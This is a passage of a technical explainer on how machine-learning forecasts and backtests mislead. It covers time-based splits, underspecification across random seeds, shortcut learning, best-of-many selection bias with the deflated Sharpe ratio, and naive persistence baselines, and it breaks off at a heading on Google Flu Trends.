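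A random split can miss the problem even when the link has already broken. Suppose the proxy's accuracy falls to 50% for the last 200 of the 1,000 days. Its accuracy over the whole record is then 82%, and a random split reproduces that figure in both the training and test sets. The best rule for these mixed data is the same as before. It scores 86.0% on the test set, against 78.4% for the majority vote, but 65.8% on the most recent days, which are the best guide to the next one.

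A split by time that keeps those last 200 days for testing gives scores of 65.8% and 78.4%, so the developer sees the failure. But if the break comes 100 days later, halfway through the test window, the proxy is right on 70% of the test days overall and the two rules tie. If it comes later still, the shortcut scores higher, and if it comes after the record ends, the split by time gives the same 91.0% as a random split. The test window has to contain enough days from after the break. Scoring each month separately also helps, because an average over the window can hide the drop.

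Hospital records provide a real example. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) studied 21,877 intensive care stays between 2001 and 2012. The public version of these records disguises the dates to protect patients, so earlier researchers had split the records into training and test sets at random. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true years and trained models to predict whether a patient would die in the unit, using data from the first 24 hours of the stay. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

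With the years shuffled, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.82 on the raw measurements. When each year was predicted from all the earlier ones, the average score was 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between years. The largest drop from the first test year was 0.29. It came after the hospital changed its record system in 2008 and gave every measurement a new code, such as 220045 instead of 211 for heart rate. A backtest that ended in 2007 would have missed this drop. Most of the models also recovered slowly, even though they were refit each year on all the data up to that point.

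When the researchers grouped the 181 measurements into 68 clinical categories that covered both systems, the random forest scored 0.86 on the random split and 0.85 on average by year, and its largest drop was 0.06. This is stronger evidence about how to split data than about shortcuts, because heart rate mattered as much after 2008 as before but was no longer recorded under the code the models used.

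Many datasets cannot be split by time. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 datasets used to compare models on tabular data. Excluding those with other faults, it found 53 that might drift because they were collected over time, but only 15 of these had the timestamps needed for such a split. It also introduced eight industrial datasets with timestamps. Testing on later data instead of a random sample changed the ranking of the methods and reduced the lead of XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. A random split can therefore mislead a developer about which model to choose as well as how well it will perform. But drift can change a ranking even when no model relies on a shortcut, so this result does not show how much of the change came from proxies.

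Splitting by time has a drawback during development, because a validation period at the end of the record takes the newest data away from training. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compared ways of splitting on the same benchmark and proposed a new split by time that performed about as well as a random split and gave more stable results.

### The gap between training and testing

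Developers often leave a gap between the training and test periods because some outcomes take time to become known. Suppose a model forecasts average sales over the next 30 days, and testing starts on 1 June. A training example dated 31 May has an outcome that covers 1 to 30 June, and the first test example has one that covers 2 June to 1 July. These outcomes share 29 days, so the training data contain most of the first test outcome, which a real forecaster would not have had on 1 June. Dropping the training examples dated 2 to 31 May removes the overlap. In finance this is called *purging*. An *embargo* is a further gap after the test period, used when some training data come later than the test.

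A gap between the training and test data also makes the test more realistic if the model will be some weeks old when people use it. Neighbouring days tend to be alike, so a model tested on the day after its training data ends tends to score better than it would weeks later.

None of this breaks the link between a proxy and the outcome. In the worked example, the rule scores 91.0% whether the gap is a day or a year, as long as the proxy is still right on 90% of days. A longer gap may place the test window after the link breaks, but only by luck, and it leaves less data for training. Nestor and colleagues used a different kind of gap, between the prediction and the event. They included only stays of at least 36 hours, so that at least 12 hours separated the last input from the death or discharge. This prevents leakage within a patient's record but puts no gap between the training years and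 the test years.

### Underspecification

In the worked example, the best rule clearly beats the majority vote on held-out data, although the ranking reverses if the proxy becomes uninformative. The same data barely distinguish the best rule from a worse shortcut, always following the proxy, which scores 90.0%, one point less. On 1,000 held-out days, the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points, so the proxy-only rule will score higher in roughly one test in ten. If the proxy's accuracy then falls to 50%, the proxy-only rule does no better than a coin toss, while the best rule still scores 65.8%.

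D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with similar held-out performance. Those models may use different rules, and which one training produces can depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the examples.

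They distinguish this from *structural* failure, in which a model needs the proxy to get the best held-out score, as in the worked example. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information not in the photograph, so ignoring them would lower the score. If structural failure explained everything, models that differed only in their random seed should all fail in the same way.

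D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs, using different random seeds. Their average accuracy on the ordinary test set was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, average accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's ordinary score barely predicted its rank on altered pictures.

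The researchers also measured reliance on a proxy directly. The task was to work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, and the proxy was the link between gender and occupation. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, using five seeds for the initial training and 20 for the later training on the task. All 100 had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. They then measured how closely each version's gender associations followed the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and were almost unrelated to accuracy. A developer who trained one version and checked only its test score would not have known how strongly it relied on gender.

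The seed explains only part of these failures. Pixelation reduced the average accuracy of the image networks by 56 points, far more than the networks differed from each other, and even the best of the 100 language models had a clear gender correlation. Such shared failures fit better with a systematic preference in training, such as a preference for easily available features. However, D'Amour and colleagues point out that varying only the seed underestimates the problem, since developers make many other arbitrary choices.

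Underspecification can also affect forecasts that involve no proxy. A standard model of an epidemic has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period of $D$ days. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the first weeks of data reveal this difference but not the two values separately. The highest share of the population infected at one time is approximately

$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D} .$$

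Early growth is 0.1 a day both with $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 5$ and with $\beta = 0.15$ and $D = 20$, but the peak is 6% of the population in the first case and 30% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early data and got peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the value of $D$ they started the fit from. Holding out some of the early days would not have helped, because both parameter settings predict them equally well. Outside information about how long patients remain infectious would have helped to choose between them.

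The two kinds of failure differ in how much removing the proxy lowers the model's score. In the worked example, dropping it lowers the backtest score by 12.6 points. D'Amour and colleagues also examined a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead and found that it relied on the times at which staff ordered laboratory tests. The timing of these orders may differ between hospitals and change over time. In a preliminary experiment, a version trained without the timestamps performed just as well on held-out data. In such cases a developer can impose further requirements without losing accuracy. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) does this for a model of prostate cancer risk, basing the extra requirements on what clinicians expect of its predictions.

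Much recent work on seeds concerns variation in the ordinary score. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that accuracy on one standard language task had a variance of 18.22 across five seeds, a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating the same training recipe with different seeds produced about twice as much variation as the sampling of test questions did. A small lead on held-out data may therefore be luck. These differences between runs are not underspecification in the strict sense, because they show up in the ordinary score.

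*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds variation between seeds to a statistical test of whether one medical-imaging model is better than another. In simulations, this raised the evidence needed to claim that one model was better. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers rarely compare several seeds for large language models because training them is expensive, and the seed's effect on the models' behavioural biases remains largely unexplored.

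Scores from a single source can still mislead with current models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested whether probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, can recognise unanswerable questions. Within a dataset, the probes averaged between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of six language models. Across datasets, they failed for four of the six models, with failure defined in advance as an average of 0.65 or less, or a drop of at least 0.20. The probes transferred better between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason. They may therefore have learned to recognise particular kinds of unanswerable question, which a test within one dataset would not reveal.

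### Is this only distribution shift?

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Shortcut learning could be just another name for its effects. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) come close to this view in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, explaining that correlations are called spurious because they tend to change as real-world distributions shift. This account is enough to explain the worked example. The rule was the best one for its period, so better training on the same data would have produced the same rule. The whole loss came from the fall in the proxy's reliability.

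Dataset shift alone doesn't explain why a model relies on a proxy when a core feature makes the proxy unnecessary. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input was a proxy that was right 90% of the time, and another was a core feature that always equalled the outcome. The other 298 were noise. The proxy's values were ten times as large as the core feature's. The classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but stayed below 40% on test data in which the proxy was right only 10% of the time.

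On new examples, the classifier was right about 90% of the time when the proxy was right and about 30% of the time when the proxy was wrong. This implies an accuracy of about 84% on held-out data like the training data (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%), although the core feature alone would have given 100%. The classifier therefore performed badly before any shift, but a developer who saw the 84% score would have recognized this only if they knew that 100% was possible.

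Puli and colleagues trace the problem to the logistic loss. When a linear classifier can separate the training examples, longer training moves it towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Because the proxy's values are large, using it keeps the weights small. The classifier then uses the noise to fit the examples on which the proxy is wrong, which does not help with new examples. Losses that favour equal margins across examples reduced reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks without changing the data.

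The same shift can also harm one model and leave another almost unaffected. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) built two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The lower part, a coat or a dress, was the core feature, and the upper part was a proxy that matched the class perfectly in training. When the proxy was an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to learn than the clothes, ResNet-18 scored 99.12% on validation data and 98.95% after the researchers blanked out the proxy. When the proxy was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier to learn than the clothes, ResNet-18 scored slightly higher on validation data, at 99.95%, but only 50.75% with the proxy blanked out.

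*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which is a model's use of that correlation. These results support the distinction, since a change in the correlation harms only a model that uses it. Knowing a model's shortcuts therefore helps predict which shifts will damage it, but not when a correlation will break. Shortcut learning is also a less complete explanation for forecasting than for these experiments, both of which had a core feature that determined the outcome exactly.

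In the worked example, both explanations can apply. Suppose training produces the cruder rule that always follows the proxy, and the proxy's accuracy then falls to 50%. The rule scores 50.0%, which is 28.4 points below the majority vote. Better training would have recovered 15.8 of those points by finding the best rule for the period. The other 12.6 come from the shift, and training aimed only at accuracy in that period could not have recovered them.

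## How does picking the best of many backtests inflate the score?

In the worked example, the developer tried only one model. In practice, developers often try many versions and keep the one with the best score, which inflates that score even if none of the versions can predict anything.

*Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* (Bailey, Ger and colleagues, 2014) describes an old fraud that uses the same effect. A financial adviser writes to 10,240 people, telling half that a stock will rise and half that it will fall. A month later, the adviser does the same with only the 5,120 who received the correct forecast. After ten rounds, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row, and they are impressed because they don't know about the other 10,230. Someone who sees only the best of many backtests is in the same position, even if the developer didn't intend to deceive anyone.

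### The best of N strategies without skill

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out the size of the effect for the Sharpe ratio. Suppose a developer backtests $N$ strategies on $y$ years of data, and every strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. The measured annual Sharpe ratios then scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. The expected value of the highest one is approximately

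$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{y}}\left[(1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right],$$

where $Z^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$, $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant and $e \approx 2.718$. The first term uses the level that one strategy in $N$ exceeds on average. The second uses a higher level, because the best score is occasionally far above the first.

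For $N = 10$ the two levels are 1.28 and 1.79, so the bracket is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57. The table gives the expected best Sharpe ratio for other cases.

| Strategies tried | 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 |

Much of the inflation comes from the first few trials. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 raises the expected best score by only about half. More data reduces the inflation, but halving it takes four times as many years. Keeping the expected best score of strategies with no skill down to 1 takes 5 years of data for 45 trials and 10.6 years for 1,000.

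The formula assumes that returns are normally distributed and independent over time, that $N$ is fairly large, and that the strategies are independent of each other. The last assumption is often wrong, because developers tend to try small variations on one idea. In one example, Bailey and colleagues simulated about four years of daily prices as a random walk, which nobody can predict. They searched 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule that differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss at which to sell, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A significance test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that the true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

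For 8,800 independent strategies, the formula gives about 1.9. The score of 1.27 matches what it gives for about 100. This is only one simulation, but the lower score makes sense because the strategies overlap, which reduces the inflation without removing it. For example, a rule that buys on the 11th trading day of the month and holds for four days has mostly the same returns as one that holds for five.

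The advantage disappears on new data. Bailey and colleagues ran a similar search 400 times for *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*. The winners' Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 in the data used to choose them and on zero in new data. The winner can even do worse than average if performance tends to reverse. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies whose cumulative profits drift back towards a long-run level, closing half of any gap in about 138 observations. After the best run, a strategy's cumulative profits are usually well above that level, so it tends to lose money afterwards.

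The same calculation works for other scores. Suppose 100 models guess at random whether the shop's sales will be above or below their median, and the developer tests them on 1,000 days. Each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the expected best is 50 + 2.53 × 1.6, or about 54%. Using held-out days does not prevent this inflation if the developer scores all 100 models on them and keeps the best one. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2015) points out a further problem in finance. An experienced researcher already knows how markets behaved in the held-out period and may design the strategy accordingly, consciously or not.

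### The deflated Sharpe ratio

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and Lopez de Prado, 2014) introduced a test that corrects for picking the best of many backtests. It compares the selected backtest's Sharpe ratio with the highest one expected from luck alone, instead of with zero.

The developer first counts the trials, $N$, including the abandoned ones, and calculates the variance $V$ of their Sharpe ratios. These are daily ratios, which one multiplies by the square root of the number of trading days in a year to get annual ones. The threshold is

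$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)+\gamma\,Z^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\right)\right].$$

The developer then takes the winner's daily Sharpe ratio $SR$ over $T$ days, together with the skewness $s$ of its returns (their asymmetry) and their kurtosis $k$ (which is higher when extreme returns are more common, and is 3 for a normal distribution). The deflated Sharpe ratio is

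$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - s\,SR + \frac{k-1}{4}SR^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a common rule is to accept the strategy if it is at least 0.95.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years, or 1,250 trading days, with normally distributed returns. Its daily ratio is 1.5/√250 = 0.095. If the developer tried no other strategies, the threshold is zero and the result is above 0.999. Now suppose the strategy was the best of 100 independent trials and $V$ is 1/1,249, roughly the value for strategies without skill. The threshold rises to 0.072 a day and the result falls to 0.79. With 1,000 trials, the result is 0.54. The returns are the same in all three cases, so nobody can judge the backtest without knowing the number of trials.

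The probability that a fund has skill also depends on the shape of its return distribution. Slides by López de Prado on the website of the finance group QWAFAFEW (2017) compare two funds with the same estimated Sharpe ratio of 1.59. The probability of skill, measured against a threshold of zero, was 0.982 for the fund with normal returns and 0.913 for the other.

The number of trials is often the hardest input to establish because researchers rarely report it. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which assesses trading strategies found with language models, counts the trials from a log of every distinct strategy that the search evaluated. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses the effective number of independent trials, which is smaller when many of the trials are near-copies. Counting every near-copy as a separate trial makes the threshold too high, and forgetting abandoned attempts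 makes it too low.

A strict threshold also rejects good strategies. Suppose a strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 is among 1,000 independent trials on five years of data. It needs a measured ratio of about 2.2 to reach 0.95. With a standard error of about 0.45, it will do so only about 0.4% of the time. In a more extreme case, *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had 545 trials and only 139 test days, which put the threshold at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized, far above the ratio of any strategy in the study. The test could hardly have accepted anything with so little data, so the failures are weak evidence about whether the strategies had skill. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) therefore separates the robustness of a result from whether the rule for accepting results works and what its drawbacks are.

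### The probability of backtest overfitting

The second correction compares the candidates with each other. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* defines the quantity in its title as the probability that the candidate with the best score in the data used for selection ranks below the median candidate in other data. The estimate needs only the returns of every candidate in every period, with no knowledge of how the strategies work. fynance's *pbo*, the documentation of a software function for the purpose, sets out most of the procedure:

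1. Divide the history into an even number of consecutive blocks, for instance 16.
2. Use 8 of the blocks for selection and the other 8 for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this, and the procedure goes through all of them.
3. For each split, find the candidate with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection blocks.
4. Rank that candidate among all the candidates in the test blocks, counting from the worst, and divide its rank by the number of candidates plus one. The result, $r$, is close to 1 for the best candidate and close to 0 for the worst.
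5. Calculate $\ln(r/(1-r))$, which is negative when $r$ is below 0.5. The share of splits with a negative value is the estimated probability of overfitting.

With 99 candidates, a winner that ranks 30th from the bottom in the test blocks has $r = 0.3$ and a value of −0.85, so that split counts towards the total. If no candidate has any skill and their returns are independent, the winner's later rank is random and the estimate should be around 50%. quinfer's *Lab 6B*, a teaching exercise, applies the procedure to 200 simulated strategies of this kind.

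Neither correction detects a shortcut that worked throughout the backtest. In the shop example, the best rule for the period fails when the proxy does, yet it beat the majority vote by about nine standard errors on 1,000 held-out days. Luck cannot explain that lead, since even the best of 10,000 trials with no skill is expected to be only about 3.9 standard errors above zero. The probability of overfitting would also be close to zero if the candidates were this rule, the majority vote and the rule that always follows the proxy. One of the two rules that depend on the proxy would win the selection blocks and almost never come last in the test blocks, because the proxy is right on about 90% of days in both.

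### Why selection favours one large bet

The expected best score depends on how widely the scores vary as well as how many there are. Suppose two groups of ten forecasters have the same average skill, but luck moves the scores in the second group twice as much. The expected best score is 1.57 units above average in the first group and 3.15 in the second, so the overall winner will usually come from the second. A forecaster can increase this variation by making many answers depend on one event.

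Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, apply this argument to tests of forecasting by language models. They imagine a system that forecasts political and economic events for 2025 in September 2024. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election that November. A good forecaster would estimate each probability under both results and average the two, but a forecaster who wants to top the ranking should treat one result as certain.

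An example with Brier scores shows why. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower is better. Suppose parties A and B are equally likely to win an election, and a test has 100 questions about events that each have an 80% chance of happening if A wins and a 20% chance if B wins. Once the winner is known, the events are independent. One forecaster assumes that A will win and answers 80% to every question. Another assumes that B will win and answers 20%. The third does not know who will win and answers 50%, which is the correct probability.

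| Forecaster | Expected score if A wins | Expected score if B wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes A wins | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Assumes B wins | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Answers 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If A wins, the first forecaster's expected score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. The calibrated forecaster has the best average score but will almost always finish second. Adding questions makes a second-place finish more certain, because it reduces the luck on individual questions while all of them still depend on the same election. Paleka and colleagues get the same ranking with logarithmic scores and probabilities of two thirds and one third.

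The effect also occurs when the race is uneven. If A has a 60% chance of winning, the calibrated answer is 56%, with an expected score of 0.246. Answering as if A were certain to win gives a worse expected score, 0.304, but still beats the calibrated answer about 60% of the time.

Some people make such bets on purpose. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who "tried to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning". But the ranking can favour large bets even if nobody intends to make one. If developers test many models that lean in different directions, one that happens to lean the right way is likely to come first, and its score will overstate its ability. It is unclear how often this happens with language models. Paleka and colleagues note that the models' forecasts are not very consistent with each other, which would make it hard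 for a model to keep to one assumption across hundreds of questions.

They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own hidden events. The forecast dates have to differ between periods, as well as the outcome dates. If every forecast dates from September 2024, questions about spring and autumn 2025 all depend on the same election. With five periods like the one in the table, each with its own election, a forecaster who bets on every election must guess at least four correctly to beat the calibrated one overall. The probability of that is 6/32, or 19%. With ten periods, the bettor needs at least eight, and the probability falls to 5.5%.

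Picking the best forecaster can undo part of this benefit. If 32 forecasters between them predict every possible combination of results in the five elections, one will guess all five correctly and score about 0.16, and five more will beat the calibrated forecaster. The winner's record would look like consistent skill over five periods, just as the adviser's forecasts did to the last ten recipients.

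A model with a dominant proxy makes a similar bet, because all its forecasts depend on the same link continuing to hold. Among many candidate models, those whose proxy happened to hold during the backtest will have the highest scores. The winner of the first contest run by Quantopian, a platform where members of the public wrote and tested trading algorithms, described such an entry in an online discussion. The winner had searched the web for stocks that had done well in the backtest period and bought them, with no bets on falling prices. The backtest therefore benefited from hindsight, and the strategy was exposed to the market as a whole. It did very well in the one-month contest, then failed as the market declined.

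### How backtests compare with later results

In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 algorithms that users had developed and backtested on Quantopian. Each had at least six months of later data not used in its development. Common backtest measures such as the Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, equivalent to a correlation below 0.16.

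This relationship is weak partly because of noise. An annual Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4. Suppose the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, and each developer ran a single five-year backtest. Even without selection, the backtests would explain only about 6% of the variation in Sharpe ratios over the next six months, so a weak relationship alone does not prove overfitting.

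The study also found that the more backtests a user had run on a strategy, the larger the gap between its backtest and its later performance. This is more direct evidence for the best-of-N argument, which predicts such a pattern. The pattern could also have another cause. For instance, users might have run more backtests on complicated strategies that were fragile anyway.

Wiecki and colleagues also trained machine-learning models on many features of the backtests at once. These models explained 17% of the variation in later performance among algorithms they had not been trained on. A portfolio chosen using the models did significantly better than one made of the algorithms with the highest backtest Sharpe ratios, so the backtests contained useful information that the Sharpe ratio missed. Volatility, the largest fall from a peak and the use of hedging were all informative. But if the later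 periods of many algorithms overlapped, hedging may have looked useful partly because of what the market did in those months.

Professional strategies show a similar gap. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) compared the backtests of 215 strategies promoted by investment banks with their live performance. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio was 73%. This better reflects what an investor experiences, because it directly compares the figures before and after launch. However, the banks presumably chose which strategies to promote partly for their good backtests, so some fall was likely even if the strategies continued to work.

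Several causes could produce a fall of about this size. Suppose a bank tries ten independent versions of a strategy on five years of data, and each has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.3. The best backtest is expected to show a ratio of about 1.0, of which 0.7 is luck, so the winner's ratio should fall by about 70% after launch even if the market doesn't change. A single strategy with a true ratio of 1.0 could fall just as far if it relied on a proxy whose link to returns weakened, or if competitors adopted the same strategy and their trades removed most of the profit (crowding). Neither study separates these causes, so the 73% is not a measure of selection alone, and even less a measure of shortcut learning.

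More recent evidence is thinner and comes from simulated trading. *VST* (2026), a paper on AI agents that search for trading strategies, selected the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios. All 20 had Sharpe ratios between 1.50 and 1.98 in the development data, but the median it reports for the set is only 0.71. *VST* cautions that even this figure should be discounted for the breadth of the search. It also reports that 47 of the 852 candidates exceeded the best-of-N threshold, which it takes as evidence that the selected set was not pure noise. Luck alone would have put only about one candidate above the threshold if the candidates had been independent. But they were correlated, so some of the 47 may be versions of the same bet.

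The backtesting software can also widen the gap. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) points out that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different programs, even if it passes every correction for multiple trials.

The timing of the fall could help separate the causes, as it does for overfitting, leakage and shortcuts. Inflation from selection disappears as soon as live trading starts, whereas crowding probably builds up over months or years. A single live record is usually too noisy to show the difference, because an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1 after one year. If the 215 bank strategies were independent, averaging them would reduce this error to about 0.07, which is small enough to tell an immediate drop from a later one. But strategies that share a dominant factor would rise and fall together, so their average would be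 much less precise.

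## What do forecasts that rest on one signal look like?

A forecast that rests on one signal can look impressive until somebody compares it with a simple rule that uses the same signal. In such comparisons, some price models did no better than repeating the last price, a flu tracker was less accurate than weeks-old reports, and some trading agents' returns came mostly from holding part of the stock market.

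### Copying the last value

The simplest forecast of tomorrow's price is today's price. Forecasters call this the *persistence* or no-change forecast. It does very well on a common measure, R², which compares a forecast's errors with the spread of the outcome:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the outcome}} .$$

Suppose a price has a variance of 100 over the test window, and its daily changes average zero and have a variance of 1. The persistence forecast predicts no change each day, so its error is the daily change and its R² is 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. But it doesn't predict whether the price will rise or fall, and its R² on the daily changes is 1 − 1/1 = 0.

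A score on price levels differs little between good and bad models. A model that explains 5% of the variance of daily changes, which would be a remarkable result, has an R² of 0.9905 on prices, compared with 0.99 for the persistence forecast. A model whose typical error is twice that of the persistence forecast still has an R² of 0.96. The score also rises with the length of the window, because a price that wanders for longer covers a wider range. Within a window of n days, the variance of a random walk is on average about n/6 times the variance of a daily change. That is about 100 times for 600 days and 1,000 times for 6,000 days, and the longer window raises the R² of the persistence forecast to 0.999.

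Copying the last price is an unusual kind of reliance on a dominant feature, because the last price will stay close to the next one. The forecasts can therefore disappoint even if conditions don't change. The fault is in the score, which mostly rewards a model for repeating what everybody already knows.

A *scaled error* corrects this by dividing the model's error by the error of the persistence forecast on the same data:

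$$\frac{\sum_t |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\sum_t |y_t - y_{t-1}|} ,$$

where $y_t$ is the outcome and $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast. A value below 1 means that the model beats copying. *POCO* (2025), which introduces a network that forecasts the activity of neurons, uses a similar score that works like R² but replaces the average of the outcome with its last value. Copying is a strong baseline there too because the recorded signals change slowly, but the network outperformed the baselines on recordings from zebrafish. For hourly air pollution during wildfires, *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026) treats persistence as the minimum that a trained model has to exceed.

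The baseline has to suit the data. At the café, last Monday's lunch is a better guide to this Monday's than Sunday's is, so the owner should compare a model with a *seasonal naive* forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle. *IND-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of industrial data, scores every forecast relative to this one, so the seasonal naive forecast scores 1. Repeating the last value scores 1.217 overall. A model that scored 1.1 would beat one of these naive forecasts but not the other.

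A weak baseline can make a model look good. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (Noguer i Alonso and Franklin, 2026) reports the best model's error for each of five US stocks as a ratio to the error of a weekly seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last week's return. The ratios range from 0.53 to 0.81, but they are low partly because the baseline is weak. Returns from one week to the next are close to independent, so repeating last week's return adds its random variation to the forecast error. If returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, always forecasting a return of zero already gives a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the ratio is lower still when extreme returns are common. Forecasting a zero return is the same as forecasting that the price won't change, which is called the persistence forecast. The pretrained models showed positive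 skill against that baseline only in a minority of cases.

Sitaula and Opitz (2026), in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, identify three practices that inflate scores in research on stock forecasting with neural networks: leaving out the persistence baseline, reporting the best of several training runs, and smoothing the test prices before scoring the forecasts. A smoothed series has fewer sudden moves, so it is easier to forecast than actual trading prices. Sitaula and Opitz argue that, together, these practices can make a forecast that is statistically no better than persistence appear to reduce the error by 30% to 40%.

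*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) is the most detailed recent comparison. It tests five *foundation models*, networks pretrained on many time series so that they can forecast a new one without further training. The models forecast the prices of Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures between 5 minutes and 2 hours ahead. Every model's forecasts had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the actual prices, but forecasting no change in price gave a higher correlation.

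Upadhyay then scored the forecast returns on data held back until the analysis plan was final. To count as better than no-change, a model had to reduce the average absolute error by at least 0.5%, with a confidence interval that excluded zero improvement. None of the 160 combinations of model, input format, horizon and market did so. With ordinary prices as input, the models' errors were 2% to 15% larger than those of the no-change forecast. Using returns as input instead brought some of the errors closer to that baseline but never below it.

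Ranking the forecasts made within each day also produced a score that overstated their quality. Suppose a rule forecasts the price change over the next hour, once at noon and again at one o'clock, and gives a lower forecast when the current price is higher. If the price rises between noon and one, the second forecast will be lower than the first. The rule then ranks the first hour above the second, which is usually correct because the price rose in the first hour. The same happens in reverse if the price falls. With independent, normally distributed hourly changes, the rule ranks the hours correctly 75% of the time, although nobody can predict either change. The ranking relies on hindsight, because nobody knows at noon whether the price will be higher or lower at one o'clock.

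Upadhyay separately tested Kronos-small, a model pretrained on financial data. Its rank correlation at 30 minutes averaged 0.188 within days but was slightly negative across all days together. A rule that predicted the price would return to its recent average had an average within-day correlation of 0.348. The rule still achieved about 95% of that score when Upadhyay gave the real one-minute returns random signs, which removes any predictable direction.

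One foundation model passed a test that Upadhyay had specified in advance, for forecasting volatility over 5 minutes. Its loss on the Nasdaq data was 2.9% lower than a standard statistical model's. However, Upadhyay had prepared its input using a weighted average of recent squared returns. The foundation model received that average as part of its input but forecast slightly worse than the average alone, which had a loss 4.5% lower than the standard model's.

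These results do not show that the models can only copy. When Upadhyay planted a strong artificial pattern in the data, the models reduced error at 5 minutes by roughly a third to half of the possible amount. The real returns may contain little to find. The study would also probably have missed a weak pattern, since even a forecaster that knew the planted rule usually failed the test when the pattern was weak. Upadhyay reports similarly cautious results from several other groups, including one that found four pretrained models no better than a random walk on 19 bonds and currencies.

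### Google Flu Trends

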